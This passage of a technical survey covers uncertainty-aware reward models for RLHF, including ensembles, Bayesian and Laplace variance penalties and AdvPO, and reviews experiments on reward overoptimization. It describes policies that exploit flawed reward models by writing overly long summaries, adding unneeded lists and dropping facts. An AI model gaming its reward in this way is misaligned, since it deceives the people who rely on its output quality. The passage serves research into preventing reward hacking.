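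The other remedy is to model pairs directly, so that the offset never appears. Xu and colleagues train a model that takes both answers as input and outputs the gap and its uncertainty. A developer with an ordinary ensemble can get a similar result by computing each member's gap, then the standard deviation of the gaps, which is zero in the table. For the Bayesian head, the equivalent is to put the difference between the two embeddings into the formula for u. The disadvantage is that these methods give one uncertainty per pair, while most penalties need one number per answer.

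In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten linear reward heads on a 2-billion-parameter language model with about 50,000 comparisons, then scored the answers in four parts of RewardBench. The median variance of an answer's score across heads was above 3 in every part. The gap between two answers' scores also varied substantially across heads, so the heads did not differ only by constant offsets. Some of this variance could still be harmless, because doubling all of a head's scores changes the gaps between them but not their ranking. The results also do not establish that the heads disagreed most where they were wrong.

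Reward models that learn a separate variance for each answer have a further ambiguity in the scale of their rewards. If people prefer whichever answer draws the higher reward, a mean gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 predicts a 76% preference for the answer with the higher mean, and so does a mean gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preferences alone cannot determine the scale, and adds information about individual answers to set it.

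### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the first careful test for language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post people preferred, using up to 93,000 comparisons. Each member started from the same pretrained model with a new random head, and training adjusted the whole network. To make the members differ more, Gleave and Irving trained each one on a random half of the data.

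The researchers first tried the ensemble on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses comparisons for people to label. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one, up to a total of 4,096. One strategy picked the comparison on which the ensemble's members disagreed most, and another picked the one with a prediction closest to 50%. A third chose a member at random and picked the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward. None of these strategies produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing at random, over five training runs with a 417-million-parameter model. Gleave and Irving note that a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the robotics and video game tasks in an earlier study.

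Active learning can fail for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty estimates; perhaps all the comparisons were about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving ran a second test, in which they trained one reward model on all the human data and treated its preference probabilities as the truth. They drew random labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on a subset of the newly labeled data, and measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Real disagreement among annotators could not distort this measure, because the true probabilities already included it.

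The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation (0.36 squared). If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, the most uncertain tenth of comparisons would contain about a quarter of the largest tenth of errors, compared with a tenth by chance. A penalty based on such an estimate would miss most of the large errors. Offsets that depend only on the prompt cannot explain the weak correlation, because the researchers measured disagreement in preference probabilities, where those offsets cancel.

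The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. Summaries given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model, and they suggest training several models from scratch instead. This would be expensive and would lose much of the benefit of using a pretrained model. Their evidence covers one task and models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, which were small even then.

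### Familiar and unfamiliar answers

Later tests with larger models used answers far from the training data, where a warning matters most. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained five 8-billion-parameter reward models and compared the spread of their scores on ordinary chat with the spread on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. The average spread was about the same for all of these. The ensemble was a baseline for the rival method the researchers were proposing. They computed the spread from the scores of single answers, so differing offsets between the models could have hidden a real increase on the unfamiliar material.

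In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between reward models tracked answer quality on unusual answers but not on ordinary ones. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how the models' disagreement correlated with the score from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The correlation was −0.05 on answers from the starting policy and −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to exploit one of the two models. They conclude that very high disagreement is a useful warning, but that penalizing disagreement on ordinary answers may only add noise to training.

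The second correlation probably overstates how well the warning would work in normal training. The adversarial policy was rewarded for answers that one model scored high and the other low, so its training favored large disagreements. An ordinary policy may instead exploit errors that both models share.

Outside language, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in five models that predict how an environment will change after an action. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error under familiar behavior, but only 0.027 under random behavior, which was unlike the training data. The task differs from reward modeling, but the result shows that an uncertainty estimate can work well on held-out data and become useless when the data shifts.

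A theoretical result in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) helps explain how the members of an ensemble can agree when none of them has learned the answer. The paper considers training labels that carry no information about a question asked later, so the best available prediction is 50%. Well-trained members all converge on 50% and their disagreement disappears, even though a single label of the right kind would answer the question. In an experiment with a slightly noisier version of this problem, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats during training, while the estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.231 to 0.00035.

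Young also analyzes the case in which the data leave some of a linear model's weights undetermined. Gradient descent never changes those weights, so the ensemble members differ in them exactly as much as they did at random initialization. In the two-coordinate example, heads trained this way would keep their initial weights for citations. They would still disagree more about the unfamiliar answer than about the familiar one, but the size of the disagreement would depend on a setting the developer chose before seeing any data. A pessimistic penalty would therefore need rescaling to be meaningful. These are simple artificial problems, and real ensembles lie somewhere between the two cases.

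Young's argument implies that the source of new comparisons matters to a reward model as well as their number. Another 100,000 comparisons of short answers may not make the reward model any more accurate on the long answers a policy has started to write.

### Four methods side by side

Most studies use one uncertainty method without comparing it with others. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compared four on equal terms: 20 small heads on a frozen language model, 8 LoRA adapters, 20 rounds of dropout, and a Bayesian linear head. The dropout version used the rewards implied by a DPO-trained policy instead of a separate reward model.

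The researchers started from two families of models. Qwen 3 is a general-purpose family, which they used in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 consists of Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that its developers had already tuned for reward modeling on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout needed more computation, so the researchers tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They chose the settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 comparisons, then repeated the training on sets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final test was RewardBench.

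To compare methods with a single number, they count a prediction as confident if the intervals around the two answers' scores do not overlap. With T for the number of correct predictions, F for the number of wrong ones, and CT and CF for the confident predictions among each, the ranking score is

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2 × F) − CF / (F + 0.2 × T)

The first term rewards confidence in correct predictions, and the second penalizes confidence in wrong ones. The constant 0.2 controls how much plain accuracy counts. Three invented models, each tested on 100 pairs, show its effect:

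| Model | Correct (confident) | Wrong (confident) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful intervals | 80 (40) | 20 (4) | 0.37 |
| Intervals of zero width | 80 (80) | 20 (20) | 0.40 |
| Zero width, more accurate | 90 (90) | 10 (10) | 0.62 |

The first model is confident in half of its correct predictions but only a fifth of its wrong ones, so its intervals help distinguish the two. The second has no uncertainty estimate and still scores slightly higher. If the constant were zero, the first model would score 0.30 and the other two would score 0. The published ranking therefore reflects both accuracy and uncertainty, and a more accurate model can rank higher even if its uncertainty estimates are no better at identifying its mistakes.

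The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. With general-purpose Qwen 3 models, the two methods that keep the language model frozen did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adjust its internal representations. Starting from a model already tuned for reward modeling greatly improved the frozen methods. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the researchers think most of those studies would have done better with a tuned one.

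Part of this improvement came from the tuned models ranking more pairs correctly. They had also learned from hundreds of times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. The Bayesian head's H does not include those earlier comparisons, because it measures uncertainty only about the last layer and treats the embedding as given. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

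Calibration varied less. According to *RewardUQ*'s project page, the expected calibration error stayed below 10 percentage points for every method, and a second measure, for the bounds, stayed below 4 points. The second measure adds up how far the lower bounds on preference probabilities exceed the observed frequencies, so it penalizes intervals that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide. When settings were chosen on UltraFeedback, the limits on the two measures were 5 points and 1 point, so calibration seems to have worsened somewhat on the new benchmark.

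The comparison also depends on the width of the intervals, which the researchers set to 2 standard deviations on each side for the heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A different multiple would change which predictions count as confident.

### What tests on fixed answers leave out

A reward model can have a low calibration error even when its individual uncertainty estimates are useless. As the first section showed, a model that gives the response it scores higher the same probability in every pair can have an error of zero. The error would stay at zero if the developer attached a random uncertainty to each pair. Young makes a similar point about the ensemble that converges on 50%, which passes every calibration check because 50% is the right prediction given the data.

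Evidence from language models in general suggests that good calibration is easy to get. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Bayesian methods for LoRA adapters with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw outputs by one constant. Temperature scaling was often competitive on the kind of question-answering test that earlier papers had used, even though it uses no information about which inputs are unfamiliar.

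Tests that sort answers by uncertainty are more informative. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, the half of the answers that ensembles or dropout marked as most certain generally had more accurate scores than a random half, though how much more accurate varied between datasets. Xu and colleagues found that their pairwise model was less accurate on the pairs it was less certain about. But these results come from answers that other models wrote, before any policy had been optimized for high scores. Optimization selects the answers that the reward model overrates most, and an uncertainty estimate that is informative across ordinary answers may be of little use for those.

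*RewardUQ* deliberately involved no policy training, so that the estimates could be judged without the many other choices that affect a PPO or DPO run. The paper argues that this gives a firmer basis for later work than expensive full runs. This design keeps the comparison clean but leaves the link to overoptimization untested. A closer test would repeat Gleave and Irving's correlation analysis on answers sampled at several stages of a training run, using a gold model to measure the errors. If the correlation fell as the KL divergence grew, a penalty based on the estimate would be least effective late in training, when the policy has moved furthest from the data.

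## Reward ensembles tested against a simulated true reward

Averaging several reward models can cancel some of their errors, and penalizing their disagreement can steer a policy away from answers that only one of them overrates. Only the penalty uses an uncertainty estimate. To test whether either method reduces overoptimization, researchers have trained policies against ensembles and used a gold reward model to simulate the true reward. The ensembles usually beat a single reward model of the same size, but much of the gain came from plain averaging, and the members shared some errors.

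### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on language models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters and their proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, all from the open Pythia family. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences served as the simulated true reward, or gold model. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model marked one as better. In the noisy version of the experiment, the researchers flipped a quarter of these labels.

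Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons with the same settings except for the random seed, which determined the output layer's starting weights and the order of the training data. The researchers compared the three rules described in the theory section: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The experiments used best-of-n sampling on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 12,500, or a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With clean labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, all three ensemble rules ended with a gold score about 30% higher than a single reward model reached on average. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. The two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization with either clean or noisy labels, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

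PPO was a harder test for the pessimistic rules. Without a KL penalty, they reduced overoptimization over 3,000 training steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of the weight a single reward model needed, eliminated it with no visible drawback. When the researchers extended the noisy-label runs to 10,000 steps with the small penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their peak.

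Validation loss did not predict which reward models would be safe to optimize. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. A developer who used validation loss to choose one of the five could have chosen a model that led to overoptimization, whereas using an ensemble removes the need to choose a single model.

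### How much of the gain comes from averaging

Coste and colleagues also compared each ensemble's final policy with the policies that used a single member. The table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble policy's answer higher. All of these comparisons used noisy labels.

| Method and size of each reward model | Mean | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
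| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging accounts for most of the gain. In PPO, the variance penalty adds seven or eight points, and with the smallest reward models averaging is hardly better than using a single member. These PPO figures vary by three or four points depending on which single member the ensemble is compared with.

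A likely reason for the difference is that best-of-n can only select among answers the starting policy already writes, while PPO can move to answers that policy would almost never produce. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement tracked quality only on unusual answers. Coste and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation, since they show that a policy maximizing the mean drifts toward answers on which the members disagree. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized the mean, but by only about 20% with a small variance penalty.

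### Members with different pretraining

Coste and colleagues' five ensemble members all started from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving had suspected that such members are too similar, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the text each one saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

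The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without contradicting them. The first two used human comparisons. A larger T5 reward model, fine-tuned on the same data as the proxies, scored the results.

The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged under best-of-n selection. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy gave the chosen summaries 2.63 on average, and models from different pretrained copies gave them 2.35. Comparing models that differed only in fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate found by comparing models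 with different pretraining.

The next table shows how often the answer selected by the mean rule beat one from the starting policy, according to the larger T5 model. The selection used n = 64 for Reddit summaries and n = 32 for dialogue.

| Reward models | Total parameters | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 770 million | 0.8 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five of 770 million, same pretraining | 3.9 billion | 81.4% | 77.6% |
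| Five of 770 million, different pretraining | 3.9 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five of 3 billion, same pretraining | 15 billion | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five of 3 billion, different pretraining | 15 billion | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining gained about two points over a single reward model of the same size, and those whose members had different pretraining gained three to six. On news summaries, ensembles helped little, and it hardly mattered whether their members shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model for that task led to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

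Penalizing disagreement among the reward models gave almost no benefit over averaging their scores here. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and PPO, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean changed the best gold score by between −0.19 and +0.04, when scores were around 2.5. This contrasts with the PPO results from Coste and colleagues, who used smaller reward models and added noise by flipping labels at random. The benefit of the penalty may therefore depend on having weak reward models or very noisy labels.

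Diverse pretraining did not always prevent overoptimization either. On the dialogue task, with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the gold score from 1.75 to 1.22 for an ensemble with different pretraining, from 1.50 to 0.04 for an ensemble with shared pretraining, and from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model. With larger reward models, the diverse ensembles' gold scores showed no such decline. But pretraining several copies of a large language model just to build a reward ensemble would be very expensive.

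### An error that the members shared

To find out what ensembles miss, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the trained policies' answers. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers contained a list, with similar shares among the answers people preferred and those they rejected. After PPO against the mean of five reward models with different pretraining, roughly half of the policy's answers contained a list. Policies trained against three of the individual members reached a similar share.

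Those percentages are no evidence that people wanted so many lists, although a list can be a good way to answer a question. The reward models had apparently learned to associate lists with quality, and PPO amplified this mild preference into frequent use of lists. Because several members made the same mistake, the mean rule used in the experiment preserved it. Taking the lowest score instead might have limited the lists if the other two members scored them lower.

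Every ensemble member rewarded certain other changes in the summaries. Reddit summaries doubled in length when the ensemble was used for training, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. News summaries became shorter and lost many of their numbers, because a summary that makes fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but may all extrapolate in the same direction far from the training data. Consistent with this, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the number of members grows, the trained policy converges to the one that is best for their average reward, including any bias they share.

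### Cheaper ensembles and what they lose

An ensemble of five separate reward models needs five times the memory and computation of a single model to score each answer. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues reduced both in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) by giving one 1.3-billion-parameter model three output heads. They trained the shared model along with the heads and used the lowest of the three scores. Each extra head is a single linear layer, whereas each extra member of an ordinary ensemble would add another 1.3 billion parameters.

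They compared this three-head design with a full ensemble of three reward models, using PPO and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model as the simulated true reward. Plain PPO overoptimized, while the three heads and the full ensemble reached similar gold scores. Taking the lowest of the three scores made the predicted preferences miscalibrated but still protected the policy from overoptimization, so the benefit did not require good calibration.

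However, the full ensemble may have been a weak baseline because it had only three members. Ahmed and colleagues write that they chose three because earlier work had found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between three members and four, and little difference between four and five. Heads that share an embedding also cannot disagree about anything the embedding leaves out, and a test on similar answers may not reveal this limitation.

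LoRA ensembles allow more variety than ensembles of linear heads because their members do not share an embedding. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), they were also more effective against reward hacking in a direct comparison. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues combined deliberately diverse LoRA adapters with an uncertainty penalty. The adapters still start from one pretrained model, so this work covers only the less effective kind of ensemble, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out.

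Weight averaging takes even less compute during policy training. In 2024 Ramé and colleagues introduced WARM (weight averaged reward models), which fine-tunes several reward models and averages their parameters into one, so scoring an answer takes only one pass through one model. *PIRA* (2025) credits weight averaging with making rewards more stable under distribution shift.

Averaging the members' weights into one model discards the information about how much their scores differ. For linear heads on a shared embedding, the averaged head outputs exactly the mean of the members' scores. In the previous section's example, five heads gave similar scores to one answer and widely different scores to another. The averaged head would score both answers 2.1, without showing that the second score was much less certain. In a deep network, the averaged model's output only approximates the mean, but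 it is still a single number.

A developer who uses WARM can therefore subtract a variance penalty or pass disputed answers to a stronger judge only if the original members stay available. Losing these options may matter little if averaging provides most of the benefit, as in best-of-n. It matters more in PPO with weak reward models, where the penalty helped Coste and colleagues' policies. Weight averaging also requires members whose parameters correspond, which in practice means they start from the same pretrained model. It cannot combine the independently pretrained models that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

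### Using disagreement to set the KL penalty

Instead of lowering the reward, Banerjee and colleagues strengthen the KL penalty where the ensemble disagrees. With s² for the variance of an answer's score across ten reward models, PPO maximizes

mean score − s² × log(policy probability / starting probability)

Plain PPO in their experiment uses a weight of 1 instead of s². An answer with a variance of 3 therefore gets three times the penalty it would get under plain PPO, so the policy has less incentive to make it more likely.

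Each method produced 80 policies, all starting from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. The average true reward was 0.31 with plain PPO and 0.34 with the variance-aware version, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the variance between runs fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of runs that ended below the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. This is an advantage for a developer who can do only one run, even without a higher average.

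A stronger KL penalty might explain part of this result. The same reward models had a median variance above 3 on standard test answers. If the variance was similar on GPT-2's answers, the penalty was more than three times as strong in the variance-aware runs as in the plain ones. Any stronger penalty keeps policies closer to the starting policy and makes their results more alike. The theorem behind the method has the same weakness, since it compares the variance-aware policy with a plain one that may move at least as far. A fairer test would give plain PPO a uniform penalty with the same average strength.

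*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a much larger effect, but its experiments use small grid worlds and simulated walking robots, not language models. In the grids, an agent can collect reward from trap squares that harm its true objective. The method divides each action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated annotators. In the largest grid, trap visits over the last 100 episodes fell 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274.

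Singha programmed the annotators to disagree about the traps. One rates them accurately, one finds them moderately appealing and one gives them highly variable scores. Uncertainty is therefore high exactly where the reward is wrong, but a developer cannot assume this of a real reward model. The division also penalizes uncertainty only when the estimated value is positive. Dividing −2 by 1 gives −2, while dividing it by 2 gives −1, so the more uncertain action looks better.

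### Simpler uses of the same effort

Most experiments compare an ensemble with one of its own members, which used a fifth of the computation or less. A developer with a fixed budget could instead train one larger reward model. Results from Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison between an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining (3.9 billion parameters in total) and a single 3-billion-parameter model. In best-of-n, the ensemble matched the single model on summaries and beat it by 1.3 points on dialogue. After PPO, with the best KL penalty for each, the ensemble's gold score was 2.04 on summaries and 2.29 on dialogue, compared with 1.73 and 2.32 for the single model.

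Several weak reward models are a poor substitute for one capable one, especially when they share their pretraining. With shared pretraining, the five smaller models did worse than the larger one in all four comparisons. In best-of-n, the gap was about four points on summaries but only 0.3 points on dialogue. Size mattered more among the smallest models. One 770-million-parameter model scored 79.2% on summaries, compared with 72.1% for five diverse models of 220 million.

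A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones with similar total capacity. The ensemble used the variance penalty. The table shows how often a judge model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the policies of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the language model GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones.

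| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Three smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

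On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model every time. On general instructions it did better, but only because the single reward model made the policy worse than before training, while the ensemble left it about as good as it started. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run, so the exact gaps are uncertain. For the smallest policy on summaries, larger ensemble members did not help either.

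Ono and colleagues' own method uses one reward model and no ensemble. For each answer, it calculates how small a change to the output layer's weights would flip the sign of the advantage:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the answer's embedding from the group's average embedding

The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − threshold/radius. An answer with an advantage of 1.0 and a distance of 2 has a radius of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.2 shrinks its advantage to 0.6. If the advantage is 0.3 at the same distance, the radius is 0.15 and the new advantage is −0.1, so training makes that answer less likely. In five of the six settings, this method had the highest win rate of the five methods tested, including 60.0% for the smallest policy on summaries. It also adds almost no computation, which makes it a hard baseline for any ensemble to beat.

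A stronger KL penalty is an even simpler alternative. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies at five to seven penalty weights per task. With a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, the best gold scores were 1.73 on summaries and 2.32 on dialogue. Averaging five such models with the same pretraining raised these to 2.36 and 2.56. The single model scored lower at every penalty weight they tried, so the ensemble did more than restrain the policy. However, Coste and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty showed that an ensemble did not replace it.

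Early stopping with a single reward model could achieve some of the gains reported for ensembles. Coste and colleagues measured their 75% improvement at the end of the search, when the single model's gold score had already fallen from its peak, so stopping at the peak would have narrowed the gap. The 30% improvement with clean labels probably reflects a more accurate reward, since they had difficulty observing any overoptimization in best-of-n without label noise.

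Stopping at the right moment also requires estimating true quality during training, which in practice means using fresh human labels or an independent reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a reward model with different pretraining would be a better monitor than another one fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because it would detect more of the overestimate. A developer who has only one such model might gain more by using it to decide when to stop than by averaging it into the reward, but none of these experiments compared the two.

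### What a gold reward model can represent

A gold reward model labels answers cheaply, so researchers can score every stage of a run, repeat the run with other seeds and add a known amount of label noise. When the gold model is much larger than the proxies, the setup also imitates one real difficulty, that human preferences are too complex for the proxy to learn fully.

Random label flips imitate human error poorly, though, because they do not teach the proxies any particular bias. A flip is as likely to favor a long answer as a short one. Real annotators may consistently favor answers that sound confident or look thorough, and every member of an ensemble would learn this bias from the annotators' labels. Neither the clean nor the noisy experiments by Coste and colleagues include this kind of shared error.

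The gold model can also share the proxies' mistakes. To check for this, Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated the policies with PaLM 2, a large general-purpose language model that had not seen the preference data. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but PaLM 2's ratings showed more overoptimization than the T5 judge's, with win rates falling as the policies moved further from their starting point. The T5 judge, which was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, had made the policies look better than they were.

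Any judge that scores general quality may miss some errors. Coste and colleagues print sample answers to show that policies trained with the pessimistic rules produce good text, while those trained on single reward models produce long, repetitive text. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with the variance penalty names the right one but places it about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The answer is fluent and avoids the repetition, so it does show less overoptimization of one kind, but it would still mislead a user.

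Access to the gold model can also make the methods look easier to use than they are. Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty for each rule by its final gold score, and Ono and colleagues tuned every method by its gold win rate. A developer training on real human preferences would have to choose the size of the ensemble's penalty without such a score. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable penalty weights worked well, so this is less of a problem for their method.

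## Bayesian and distributional reward models in optimization experiments

An ensemble provides both a more accurate average score and a measure of disagreement, so its benefits can come from either one. Bayesian and distributional reward models usually estimate uncertainty with a single network. Some leave the scores unchanged, so if subtracting an uncertainty penalty improves the policy, the improvement comes from the penalty. Others change how the reward model learns, so a better policy may simply reflect more accurate scores.

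### From curvature to a variance

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, add uncertainty to a reward model after ordinary LoRA training. The data determine a LoRA weight precisely if a small change to it would make the human choices much less probable. If even a large change would hardly affect that probability, the right value could be far from the trained one. The Laplace approximation measures this sensitivity by the curvature of the log-probability at the trained weights, and treats the weights as normally distributed with a covariance Σ equal to the inverse of that curvature.

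To turn uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a score, the method assumes that the score changes linearly with the weights near their trained values. With g for the gradient of an answer's score with respect to the weights,

variance of the score = g'Σg

Suppose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 4, and so variances of 0.01 and 0.25. One answer scores 2.0, and its score changes by 1 point per unit of the first weight. Another scores 2.5, and its score changes by 2 points per unit of the second weight. The score variances are 1² × 0.01 = 0.01 and 2² × 0.25 = 1.0. Subtracting them leaves 1.99 and 1.5, so best-of-n picks the first answer instead of the second. The Bayesian linear head applies the same formula only to the output layer, whereas this version also covers the LoRA weights in deeper layers.

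Yang and colleagues used nearly the same best-of-n design as Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter proxy. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall at high KL divergence. Subtracting the variance or the standard deviation improved the gold score considerably, with the variance perhaps slightly better at low divergence. The penalty grew with n, as expected if selection favors uncertain answers. The paper plots these results but does not state the size of the gains.

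This is nevertheless a clean test of uncertainty, because the Laplace approximation does not change the scores before the penalty is subtracted. But the test could not distinguish real uncertainty from something simpler that correlates with it, such as an answer's length.

An ensemble improved on the single model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. Yang and colleagues assume that the members' errors are independent, so five members that each have a variance of 1.0 have a combined variance of 0.2. This figure is probably too low, because members trained on the same comparisons share some errors. It also does not account for how much the members' scores differ. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that the method achieved the highest gold reward in RLHF without a KL penalty, but this workshop version reports no RLHF results for the method.

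### One adversary for the whole policy

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, also keep the original reward model. Its score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of an answer's embedding e. Their method, AdvPO, considers every set of output weights φ that lies close enough to the trained weights φ̂:

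(φ − φ̂)'M(φ − φ̂) ≤ b²

M is the sum of ee' over all answers in the training comparisons, plus a small constant on the diagonal. This confidence region is narrow for features that many training answers have and wide for rare ones. The constant b sets its overall size.

A penalty on each answer separately would use the lowest score that any φ in the region gives that answer, which is b√(e'M⁻¹e) below the original score. Each answer would then face a different worst-case reward function. AdvPO's adversary must instead choose a single φ for the whole policy. It picks the one that most lowers the policy's average reward relative to a set of reference answers, such as the answers that people preferred. With g for the policy's average embedding minus the reference answers' average, the deduction for one answer is

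deduction = b × e'M⁻¹g / √(g'M⁻¹g)

Suppose the only feature is length relative to the reference answers, and M and b are both 1. Three quarters of the policy's answers are one unit too long and the rest are one unit too short, so g is 0.5. The separate penalty subtracts one point from every answer, so their order stays the same. AdvPO subtracts one point from the long answers and adds one to the short ones, because no single reward function can undervalue both. The average deduction is 0.5 instead of 1, and training now pushes against the policy's drift toward long answers. AdvPO's approach closely resembles the pessimistic value in Zhu and colleagues' theory, but in a form that PPO can use.

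The proof that the region contains the true weights assumes an infinitely wide network. A more practical problem is that M counts whole answers, while comparisons only provide information about the differences between answers. In the earlier legal advice example, the answers in 99 comparisons differed in practicality but never in the number of court cases cited. If each of those answers cited one case, AdvPO's formula would give an answer with the embedding (0, 1) an uncertainty of 0.10 × b, even though the comparisons contain no information about the value of citations.

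Zhang and colleagues checked the estimate on answers sampled every 10 steps of a PPO run, which fixed datasets do not include. The proxy and policy each had 7 billion parameters, and the gold model had 13 billion. The uncertainty estimate generally rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models did not help. This is encouraging, but both the gap and the distance from the training data grow during a run, so an estimate could rise with them without showing which answers in a batch the proxy overrates.

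With no KL penalty and 30% of the labels altered, plain PPO's gold score eventually fell on both datasets over 1,500 steps, while AdvPO's stayed high. AdvPO also stayed much closer to the starting model. Because the plain PPO runs had no KL penalty, this experiment does not show that AdvPO is better than PPO with a well-chosen KL penalty.

A second experiment used real human preferences from Anthropic HH (conversations with an assistant) and TL;DR (Reddit posts to summarize), with a KL penalty for every method. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost on 200 conversations and 100 posts; the rest were ties.

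| AdvPO's opponent | HH: won / lost | TL;DR: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |
| Separate penalty on each answer, same uncertainty | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Penalty from three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |

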